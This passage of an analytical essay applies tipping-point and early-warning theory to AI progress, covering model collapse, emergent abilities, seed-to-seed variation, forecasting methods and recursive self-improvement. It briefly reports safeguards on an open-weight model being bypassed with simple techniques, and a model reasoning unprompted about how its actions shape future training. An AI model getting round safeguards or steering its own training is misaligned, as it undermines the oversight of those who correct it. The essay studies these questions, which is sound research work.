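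Reviewers who check AI output are in a similar position to the endoscopists. Park and colleagues cite a study in which 42% of non-expert physicians accepted wrong diagnoses from an AI. A single figure like that can't give early warning, but a hospital could slip known errors into the work every week and record how many its staff notice and how long they take to improve again after a bad spell. Among institutions, power grids have dense records and well-understood controls. Slower recovery from disturbances in a grid would warn of a blackout, but not of the wider collapse that Kasirzadeh describes.

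The control parameter may move too fast for any of these. By the estimates above, K went from 0.57 to 0.96 in about two years, which cuts the recovery rate γ(1 − K) by a factor of more than ten, and AI that speeds up AI research could make the next rise quicker. Pilots' skills, by contrast, fade over decades. Lambiotte simulated a similarly fast change, in which people reconsider their use of AI about once a week and its benefit climbs from 0.1 to 1.2 in two years. Half the population has adopted AI only when the benefit reaches 1.11, far beyond the fold at 0.82, so a population can be past its tipping point while most people still work without AI.

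Lambiotte's model can also tip without a slow approach to the tipping point. The runs started at low adoption with a benefit of 0.6, which was then temporarily raised to 1.2, as might happen during a period of low prices. When the boost lasted 15 weeks, adoption fell back to its low level in every run. When it lasted 17 weeks, adoption stayed high in every run, even after the benefit returned to 0.6.

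This suggests an experiment that needs no long record. A company could give similar teams free access to an AI tool for different lengths of time, then measure how quickly each team returns to its old habits. If teams with longer access took longer to return, that would be critical slowing down in the variable where the equations predict it. A team that never returned would be evidence of a second stable state. Krakauer proposes a related test in which researchers make a tool more available to individuals and then less available to the same people. If there are two stable states, unaided skill should collapse at one level of availability and recover only at a much lower one.

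## Do separately trained models share a state that can be pulled back?

The teams in that proposed experiment would carry their habits from one week to the next, so a researcher could disturb them and time how long they took to recover. A new AI model need not carry over anything from earlier ones, because a developer can start it from random numbers. The views first divide here, because capability itself can tip only if something connects one model to the next and recovers when disturbed. No such connection is needed if thresholds are only lines that people draw.

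### Why a curve over scale has no recovery rate

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) traces the idea that abilities emerge suddenly to a 2022 paper that plotted models' accuracy on several benchmarks against their scale. Each point on such a graph is a different model, so the graph is a response curve, showing how accuracy varies with scale. Early-warning theory instead needs a trajectory, the path of one system through time.

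*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses five sizes of Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. Researchers could train these fifty models in any order, or all at once, and get the same curve across sizes. By contrast, shuffling ten years of measurements from a lake would destroy the pattern that early-warning statistics detect.

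An analyst could still calculate a lag-1 autocorrelation by comparing each model with the next larger one, but the result would depend on how the sizes are spaced. Adding models of 100 and 130 million parameters between the existing ones of 70 and 160 million would make neighbouring points more alike and raise the autocorrelation, even though none of the existing models had changed.

A small model also does not recover from a disturbance on its own. If someone alters some of its weights at random, its scores drop and stay down. More training would probably restore them, and the time this took would give a real recovery rate. But that rate would describe only that model's training, since nothing that happened to the 70-million-parameter model would affect the 160-million-parameter one.

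Ecologists also draw response curves, such as the S-shaped curve of the harvested population in the first section. Each point on that curve is a level to which a living population returns, and one population can move along the curve as the harvest grows, whereas no model moves along the Pythia curve.

### What would have to pull capability down

The fold model of capability has a damping term that would pull capability back down if investment stopped. The example in *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* with a fold at about 270 units of time has a damping rate of 0.4. If investment stops at 200 units, when capability is about 20, the model's equation gives a fall to 10 in about 2 units and to 0.2 in about 12 units. If the run-up to the fold took ten years, the field would lose half its capability within about a month of a complete halt in spending.

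A real model keeps its abilities when spending stops. The difficulties that the damping represents slow progress but don't undo it. In an equation for difficulty, each unit of investment would add less capability as capability grew, and capability would stay where it was when investment stopped. Capability could still speed up its own growth, but there would be no stable state for it to lose.

Some things in AI do decay. Staff leave, chips wear out, and a model's knowledge of the world goes out of date. But these losses mostly take years, as does growth in investment, so capability would never settle before investment had grown further. This breaks the theory's condition that the control parameter change slowly compared with recovery.

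Perrier's model also does not specify what brings an AI system back to its safe state. Corrective training is a candidate, and to study it across a line of models, researchers would measure how many generations an unwanted behavior persists despite that training.

### What passes from one model to the next

A line of models could still be one continuing system if enough passed from each generation to the next. Let y be how far a model departs from some normal level, and let ρ (rho) be the fraction of that departure which its successor inherits:

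next y = ρ·y + noise

If ρ is 0, the successor inherits nothing and the models are separate. If ρ is 1, every departure persists indefinitely, and new ones add to it. Recovery requires a value in between, so the theory needs both inheritance and something that shrinks departures over generations. In the terms of the first section, ρ is the lag-1 autocorrelation from one generation to the next, and the recovery rate is −ln ρ per generation.

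Code and methods carry over between models. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes new training software built on the software for the earlier GLM-4.5. Sometimes the weights carry over too. According to TMTPost's *实测GLM-5.3*, a hands-on review, Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from further training. The objection that models are separate objects does not apply to versions like these.

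Separately trained models still lack a restoring force in the right direction. In the fold model, capability tips upwards, so the restoring force has to push it back down after an accidental gain. But developers keep the changes that raise scores and drop the ones that lower them, so they soon correct accidental losses and keep accidental gains.

Competition between developers is one-sided in the same way. The *GLM-5* report compares the model with its rivals on the same eight benchmarks, and a company that falls behind on shared tests has a strong incentive to catch up. The gap between companies may well have a restoring force, but it closes because the company behind improves while the leader keeps its ability. A steady gap is therefore compatible with any path of the leading models' capabilities.

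### Training on earlier models' output

The best case for a real restoring force comes from research on model collapse, the gradual loss of quality when models train on text or images that earlier models generated. Real data provide that force, and a very simple model shows how.

Suppose that a model learns only one number, the average length of sentences in its training data. The true average is m, but the current model is off by y, so the sentences it writes average m + y. Its developer trains the next model on a mixture in which a share s is the current model's output and the rest is real text. The average of the mixture is

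(1 − s)·m + s·(m + y) = m + s·y

If one model is off by y, the next is off by s·y, so ρ equals the synthetic share s. The error halves each generation if half of the training data is synthetic, and does not shrink if all of it is.

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) proved a much more general version in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*. Under certain conditions, the best model that real data can produce is a fixed point of repeated retraining, and a model that starts close enough to it will return to it. For models able to match the real data exactly, at most a fraction s/(1 − 2s) of an error survives each generation.

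| Synthetic share s | Error left after one generation, sentence-length model | Variance of the error, as a multiple of the noise added each generation | Upper bound from Bertrand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.5 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 1 (no guarantee of recovery) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 | None |
| 1 | 1 | Grows without limit | None |

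This is critical slowing down across generations of models, with the synthetic share of the training data as the control parameter. In the simple model, the recovery rate reaches zero only when no real data are left. The guarantee stops holding much earlier, at a synthetic share of one third, but its condition is only sufficient, and Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether a similar condition is necessary.

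The experiments repeatedly fine-tuned image generators on all of the real images plus a set of generated ones. With 50,000 small photographs, retraining stayed stable even with as many generated images as real ones. With 70,000 pictures of faces, it was stable only with fewer than half as many generated images as real ones. Training on generated images alone went wrong every time. In theory, this decline can be slow. A bell curve repeatedly fitted to its own samples loses its spread, and in one dimension the expected spread halves in about 25 generations with 10 samples each time, or in about 275 with 100.

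*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports similar behavior in a language model with 125 million parameters, which was repeatedly fine-tuned on mixtures containing 0%, 10% or 100% real text. The model degenerated without real text, but a modest amount was enough to prevent this.

Researchers disagree about how well real data protect against model collapse. Bertrand and colleagues argue that reusing the same real data is enough, while *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations without enough fresh real data. A common remedy is to keep all earlier real and generated data in the training set. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that some studies found this keeps the error from growing, while others found it only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof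 that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. That result concerns how good a model can become, so a small disturbance could still fade quickly.

How much one generation shares with the next also depends on the training procedure. *SIGMA* (2026) compares restarting every generation from the same base model, where only the data carry over, with continuing from the previous generation's weights, where errors can build up in both the data and the weights. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) restarts from an identical base each time and has a strong labeller check the new data, which would also catch some inherited errors. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) points out that a new model can also learn from several earlier generations at once.

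Models from different companies can also train on one another's output, and *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) treats such models as a network. In a two-company version of the sentence-length model, where each company takes half of its synthetic data from the other, a difference between them vanishes in one generation, but an error they share shrinks only by the factor s. The slowest recovery would then be in what the models have in common, and comparing them with each other would not reveal it.

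So successive models can share a state that recovers, and researchers could test for it directly. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) already uses most of the design they would need. It compares a line of models that train on their own output with a matched line that gets new real data every generation, which controls for the changes that continued training causes whatever the data. A recovery test would start two identical lines, disturb one slightly and measure how fast the gap between them closes at different shares of synthetic data.

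But training on real data keeps a model close to human writing, and without that data the model gets worse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* describes collapse as a decline that continues until the model is useless. A model reaches a dangerous capability level by getting better, so if collapse has a tipping point, it lies in the opposite direction from capability thresholds. A developer who noticed collapse could also go back to an earlier model.

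### Traits that travel through numbers

Models can also inherit preferences through data that seem unrelated to those preferences, an effect known as subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a 7-billion-parameter model that it loved a particular animal and had it write 10,000 sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the numbers alone. When the animal was a wolf, the second copy named it as a favourite animal in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%.

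This looks like strong inheritance, but it depended on small details. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains a small add-on, whose size is called its rank, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model named the wolf 50.4% of the time at rank 32, but only 20.8% at rank 8 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. The instructions given to the model before each conversation also mattered. When the usual instructions were missing at test time, the rank-32 model named the wolf only 12.9% of the time. At rank 8, telling the model in both training and testing that it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 97.9%.

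Nief and colleagues conclude that the channel is fragile. In a line of models, ρ could therefore be large in one generation and almost zero in the next, depending on settings that nobody chose with ρ in mind. They tested one teacher and one student, so their results do not show whether a preference would fade or persist over several generations. Nothing in the procedure pulls the preference back to a normal level, but it would still fade if each generation passed on only part of it.

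A line of models might also keep its own goals stable. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions would affect the training of future models. Such reasoning could in principle become a restoring force on goals, though not on ability.

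### Going back down in scale

Hysteresis has to be tested separately. A researcher would keep the data, code and training settings fixed, train models of increasing size, and note the size at which an ability appears. They would then train smaller models in the same way and check whether the ability disappears at the same size. If it persists below that size, the threshold on the way down differs from the threshold on the way up, as it did in Lake Veluwe. The researcher would need several runs at every size, because whether some models learn a task depends on chance.

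If every model starts from random weights, it makes no difference whether a 70-million-parameter model is trained before or after a 410-million-parameter one. The curves for the two training orders must therefore coincide, apart from chance differences.

A more informative version would pass something from the larger model to the smaller ones, for example by training them on its output, a common technique called distillation. The smaller model might then keep an ability it could not have learned from the original data. This would look like hysteresis, but the ability might fade with further retraining. To find out, the researcher could keep retraining the small model on a mix of real data and its own output, with no more help from the large one. If half of the data were synthetic and the ability faded like the error in the sentence-length model, only about 3% of the advantage would remain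 after five generations. An ability that persisted, and returned after slight damage, would be good evidence of a second stable state.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) tests for hysteresis by varying a fine-tuning setting instead of scale. Direct Preference Optimization trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. Pollanen treats the method's β (beta) setting as the pressure to follow those preferences. Starting from Mistral-7B, a freely available model with 7 billion parameters, Pollanen trained one version for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01, so both ended at the same setting. On three logic questions, scored so that a positive number means the model favours the right answer, the first version averaged +0.29 and the second −0.12.

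The difference pointed the same way in all five pairs of runs, although one of the two statistical tests just missed the usual cut-off (p = 0.032 and p = 0.0625). The models also got worse at following instructions for a given format. However, the second version had twice as much training, and the experiment had no version with 400 steps at 0.01 throughout, so the extra training alone might have done the damage. Pollanen also stopped after 200 steps at the lower setting, and the lost ability might have come back with more steps. The experiment does show that the order of training can matter when training continues from the same weights, but a developer who starts a new model from scratch isn't continuing from existing weights.

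### A ratchet is not hysteresis

A capability can be hard to withdraw even without a second stable state. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic publication, reported that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. Anyone can download that model's weights from its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*.

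Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells competing models and has an interest in this comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

A worldwide halt in AI spending would not delete the copies. This resembles the fold model, in which capability stays high after investment falls to zero, but the mechanism is more like a ratchet, which turns only one way.

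| Type of change | When conditions go back | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible response | The ability disappears at the size where it appeared | The system returns to its level |
| Hysteresis | The ability lasts until a smaller size | The system returns to its current level |
| Ratchet | The ability stays | The system stays where the disturbance left it |

Better training methods also act as a ratchet, and their effect can be mistaken for hysteresis if the recipe changes. Suppose an ability first appears at 10 billion parameters, and two years later better methods produce it at 3 billion. A developer who then trains a 5-billion-parameter model will find the ability at a size that used to lack it. Training a model of the same size with the old recipe would show that this isn't hysteresis, because the ability would be missing again. GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 with an unchanged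 base model, which shows that ability can rise a good deal with no change in size.

The best score among available models also doesn't fall when a new model scores lower, because the older model remains available. This record over time has a high lag-1 autocorrelation because each value is at least as high as the last. An analyst looking for critical slowing down could easily mistake this for a warning sign.

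The availability of published weights arguably has a kind of restoring force, because if one website removes a popular model, users who kept copies can upload it again. But availability changes on the day a developer publishes the weights, with no gradual loss of stability beforehand. Early-warning statistics cannot anticipate the decision to publish, though testing what the model can do before its release can inform that decision.

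## Do abilities jump as models grow, and does anything warn of it?

An ability could appear abruptly from one model size to the next larger one, even if no restoring force connects the models. Developers would want warning of such a jump whether or not it is a tipping point. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often these jumps happen.

The debate began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. The paper collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters and far better at that size. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues compared such changes to phase transitions in physics and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating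 from smaller models.

One of their cases shows how hard it can be to predict abilities. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause and suggested trying another. Google's PaLM, which kept much the same design, did better than chance at 540 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues also cautioned that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed, because it depends on factors such as the quality of the training data. They added that tests giving no credit for partly correct answers can hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, small models that scored near chance were already assigning higher probabilities to the right answers.

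### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed that last point into a full explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that more than 92% of the abilities researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring methods. One gives credit only when the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option first.

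Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model with N parameters gets each token right with probability

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so p rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all k tokens right is p^k. The same formula covers any task with k steps that must all succeed.

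| Chance of getting each step right | Score on 10-step tasks | Score on 30-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Raising p, the chance of getting each step right, from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the score on 30-step tasks by more than 17. Gaps between model sizes make the rise look more abrupt. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four GPT-3 models, the largest two with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. If the smaller of these two gets each step right 90% of the time and α is −0.5, the larger gets each step right 98% of the time. The score on 30-step tasks then goes from 0.04 to 0.55, with no model in between to show a gradual rise.

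Small tests make matters worse. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about one 30-step task in 800, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 100 such tasks.

The predictions held up on GPT-3's arithmetic. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved gradually with model size. When they used more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them all-or-nothing.

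However, some dangers are all-or-nothing too. An attack on a computer network may need 30 steps to succeed one after another, and an attack that fails at step 12 doesn't do the full damage. The network's owner therefore cares about the rise from 0.04 to 0.74 in the chance that all 30 steps succeed, even if the success rate for each step improves smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows it improving continuously. The answer hardly matters for capability thresholds, because a developer could see a harmless model followed by a dangerous one in either case.

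The smooth curve can still give warning. A developer can test the steps separately on small models and calculate when the whole chain will start to work. This method does not require a restoring force, but it is less reliable than the formula suggests, for two reasons.

The formula treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not really true. Steps are harder in some tasks than in others. If a model gets every step right on half of its tasks and 80% of steps right on the other half, it averages 90% per step. It completes about half of its 30-step tasks, but the formula gives 0.9^30, or about 4%.

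The other is that a model may get a second try. If it can detect each failed step and retry it once, a success rate of 0.90 per step becomes 0.99, and its score on 30-step tasks rises from 0.04 to 0.74 without any change to the model. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

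### A corner that survives better scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues disputed both that abilities appear sharply and that nobody can foresee them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) separated these two claims in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, although that was not their aim.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports results from more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. It compares the models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text, instead of by size. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same on 12 tests. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical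 word problems in both languages, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token is about 11%.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of exam questions using a continuous measure, the probability each model gave to the correct option, and the turn remained. Snell, Wallace and colleagues got a similar result on two tests in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024).

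The two sides disagree about the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jumps in LaMDA's abilities disappeared under this measure. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, the score also improved before the loss reached 2.2, but they argue that this need not mean better answers. A simple calculation supports their argument. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model scores better only because it hedges, since neither knows anything about the question. Part of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues saw could come from this kind of hedging.

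In Du and colleagues' results, though, performance stays flat and then climbs gradually rather than jumping. Nobody could have predicted the climb from the flat part alone. Nothing in the results points to a second stable state, and their observation that loss matters more than size fits Wei and colleagues' warning against treating a particular size as special.

Some limits on small models are real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a look-up task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, however it is scored. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the dispute over metrics and loss overlooks the nonlinear interactions inside the network that produce abilities. That may be right, but it gives developers no way to predict when an ability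 will appear.

As of February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* still described disagreement among researchers about how unpredictable the jumps are. Training the same model many times had by then emerged as a more useful test.

### The same model, trained hundreds of times

Most graphs of ability against scale show one training run for each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers at each size from 200 random seeds on an addition task and 250 on a counting task, then tested them on longer problems than those in training. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

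At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, only one of which could handle the longer problems. This explains how a jump and a smooth trend can both be real. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs rose much more gradually, except at the step from two layers to three. On the counting task, two seeds with identical data and settings gave different curves, one abrupt and the other nearly straight.

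Suppose a training run has a 30% chance of producing an ability at one model size and an 80% chance at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size will see the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed 56% of the time, and will then probably conclude that the larger size unlocked the ability. But a model that failed might have succeeded with another seed. This is a problem for capability thresholds, because testing one finished model doesn't show what its training recipe can produce.

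The runs still split into clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced the exact-match score with a continuous one, the loss on whichever token the model predicted worst, so the clusters are not an effect of scoring. The split begins abruptly as models grow. No run succeeded with the smallest addition models, and two distinct clusters appeared as soon as the models had three layers, or two attention heads (the parts that pick out which earlier tokens matter) in each layer. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeed only at larger sizes, so over a range of sizes a model can learn the task but usually doesn't.

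Larger models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so Zhao and colleagues instead took two freely available Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture, although their appendix gives 20 for the larger model's mixtures.

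| Share of exam questions in the data (0.5-billion model) | What happened across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All scored around 25% or more |

With 10% exam questions, the larger model reached roughly the 25% level or higher in every run. The split in the smaller model also appeared in its loss on the exam questions, and a statistical test found that this was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). But its loss on ordinary training text had a single peak.

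But random guessing scores 25% on these questions. The models near 0% had not learned the answer format, so the clusters mostly reflect whether a model answers in the right form. They are good evidence that training can end in two distinct ways, but weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

In a third experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a wrong shortcut. With six layers, most runs used the correct rule every time, and some used the shortcut every time. With three layers, runs tended to use the correct rule around 70% of the time.

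*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* confirms the pattern in language models trained from scratch. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, only some runs of the smaller Pythia models succeeded, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Success depended on whether the model had learned to attend to the few earlier tokens that matter, and larger models learned this more reliably. However, the task was very narrow, with one prompt and one correct next token.

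### Is the spread between seeds an early-warning signal?

Since variance rises before a fold, it is tempting to read a growing spread between seeds as the same signal. The spread does grow. Suppose two clusters of scores lie a distance d apart, with little variation inside each, and a share q of the runs succeeds. The variance is then

q(1 − q)d²

For clusters 0.8 apart, this is 0.06 when 10% of runs succeed, 0.16 when half do, and 0.06 again when 90% do.

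The variance between seeds comes from mixing runs that have the ability with runs that lack it, not from slow recovery. Variance near a fold keeps growing until the system tips, but variance between seeds peaks when half the runs have the ability and then falls. A variance of 0.06 can therefore mean that the ability is rare or that nearly every run has it. Lag-1 autocorrelation, the second early-warning signal, is zero between seeds at every model size, apart from chance, because the training runs are independent. Hillebrand and colleagues relied on variation from the same kind of mixing when they searched for thresholds across many ecosystems.

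Flickering between two stable states is a closer match. A histogram of a flickering lake's condition over time has two peaks, like a histogram of test scores across training runs with different random seeds. But the lake moves between its two states, and a researcher can time how long it stays in each. A training run ends in one cluster, and the finished model stays there, so the two peaks in the test scores show what the training recipe can produce. A researcher with only a histogram could not tell whether one system was switching between states or separate runs had ended in different ones.

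Flickering and seed clusters can both give practical warning because an outcome shows up occasionally before it becomes usual. If 5% of small models have a dangerous ability, a larger model trained the same way probably has a better chance of getting it. The developer should count successes and can ignore the variance. At a 5% success rate, 20 small runs have a 64% chance of producing at least one success, and 60 runs have a 95% chance. If each small run takes a hundredth of the computation needed for the planned large model, 20 runs add 20% to the computation and 60 runs add 60%.

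Repeated training runs give only limited warning. Below the minimum capacity every run fails, so even many runs would show no sign of danger. In the counting experiment, single-layer models always failed on the longer sequences, however wide they were. The chance of success also doesn't always rise with size. On the same task, it fell and then rose again as models became wider, although the successful runs kept getting better. Nobody has repeated a leading developer's largest training runs often enough to know whether their results split into clusters like these.

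### Predicting an ability from models that lack it

Running small models many times works only if some attempts succeed. Other methods give small models extra help, so researchers can learn something even when every attempt fails.

Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning, which here means training an existing model a little further on examples of the task. They started from versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, saved at different stages of training, nearly all of which scored at chance. After fine-tuning, the better versions rose above chance, and with more examples weaker versions did too. So each amount of data D gives a pre-training loss E at which the ability appears. Snell and colleagues fitted the curve

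E(D) = k·log(D)^a + C

where k, a and C are constants, and extended it down to the handful of examples that a model sees in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

They checked the predictions against versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. For comparison, Du and colleagues found their corner at a loss of 2.2. The amount of warning varied by task. The prediction worked with models that used 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability on MMLU, 3.9 times less on school mathematics, 2.3 times less on judging grammar and 1.9 times less on common-sense questions. All of these leads are shorter than the sixfold buffer in scale that Anthropic's first safety policy required.

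Snell and colleagues also applied their method to a harder set of programming problems. The LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of them. The method predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has checked this prediction, because doing so would take a larger model trained on the same data.

A newer method reaches much further. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give the model part of the answer. They reveal the beginning of a worked solution, or hide some of its words, or let a stronger model influence which token comes next. With enough help, even small models score above zero. Scores then rise smoothly with the amount of help H and with C, the logarithm of the training computation. In its simplest form, their law is

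score = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and the βs are constants fitted to small models. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. Help and scale trade off at a fixed rate, because one more unit of H does as much as β₂/β₁ more units of C. Setting H to zero and C to the size of a planned model gives a forecast of what that model will score with no help.

The best test used Delphi, a set of models trained in the same way with increasing amounts of computation. Without hints, they scored close to zero on school mathematics until 10²² arithmetic operations of training. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the law to models with at most 10²⁰ operations and forecast the score of one with 10²³, a thousand times more. That model scored 25.9%, within 3 percentage points of the forecast. Ordinary extrapolation from the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding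 models up to 10²² only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three tests of mathematics and expert knowledge, the median error was 21 points with ordinary extrapolation and 4.3 with the law.

This is good evidence against a hidden jump in that ability for those models, because a sudden break anywhere in the thousandfold gap would probably have made the forecast wrong. It is weaker evidence about dangerous abilities. The method needs worked solutions, and writing those down for a weapon would be hazardous. In the Delphi test, the helper was a stronger model that could also see the solution. The largest Delphi model was trained with only one seed, so if runs at that size split into clusters, the forecast could have been right partly by luck.

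False alarms also need testing. van Adrichem and colleagues report separately the cases in which every model in a family scores zero, which would show whether the law predicts abilities that never appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, which concerns timing within a single training run, goes further and deliberately builds models that cannot learn the ability, to test for false alarms. Missed abilities may matter more. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes earlier work on forecasting which passages a model will memorise, which judged forecasts mainly by the share of memorised passages they caught. A safety team would probably also put catching true cases first, unless false alarms became so frequent that people started ignoring the warnings.

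These forecasts all assume that the large model uses the same training recipe as the small ones, and developers rarely keep a recipe for long. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text, and the second acquired two of the abilities earlier. They tested their method on one of those two abilities and, after fitting it to small models of each version, correctly predicted which version would acquire it first. A developer who changes the data would therefore have to train new small models before the large one, which costs far less than training the large one to find out.

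## Does AI speeding up AI research create a real tipping point?

Forecasts from small models hold only while the training recipe stays the same, and AI systems now help to change the recipe. If better models find recipes that produce still better models, the result is a feedback loop. The thresholds for weapons have no such loop, because a model does not become more capable by helping a novice make a poison. Automated AI research is therefore the best candidate for a tipping point in the dynamics of AI progress, and economists have already modeled it with equations.

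### How research feeds back

Most of these equations start from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, as do those of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The software level A measures how little computation it takes to train a model to a given ability, so A doubles when better methods halve the computation. Research raises A at the speed

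dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

where R is research input: people, AI systems and the computation they use for experiments. The exponent λ is the return to research input. At λ = 0.5, four times as much research only doubles the speed, because researchers get in one another's way. (Economists chose the letter. It has nothing to do with the recovery rate, which appears in words from here on.) The exponent β sets how fast progress gets harder. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same research produces.

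The feedback comes in through R. Suppose that software 1% better adds f% to research input, while hiring, chips and everything else make it grow at a rate n. Research input then grows at n + f·g, where g is the growth rate of A. Since g = R^λ · A^(−β), taking logarithms and differentiating gives

g′/g = λ(n + f·g) − β·g = λn − (β − λf)g

The left side is the rate at which growth speeds up. If β − λf is positive, fast growth slows itself down, and if it is negative, fast growth speeds itself up.

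Economists usually write the dividing line as r = 1. Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers the case where AI does all the research, so doubling the software doubles the number of AI researchers and f = 1. In that case, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles when research input doubles. One extra doubling of research input leads to r doublings of software, which supply r more doublings of research input, and so on. The total number of doublings of research input, 1 + r + r² + …, is finite if r is below 1 and grows without end otherwise. If AI does only part of the research, r = λf/β. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 under the same conditions as Eth and Davidson's r.

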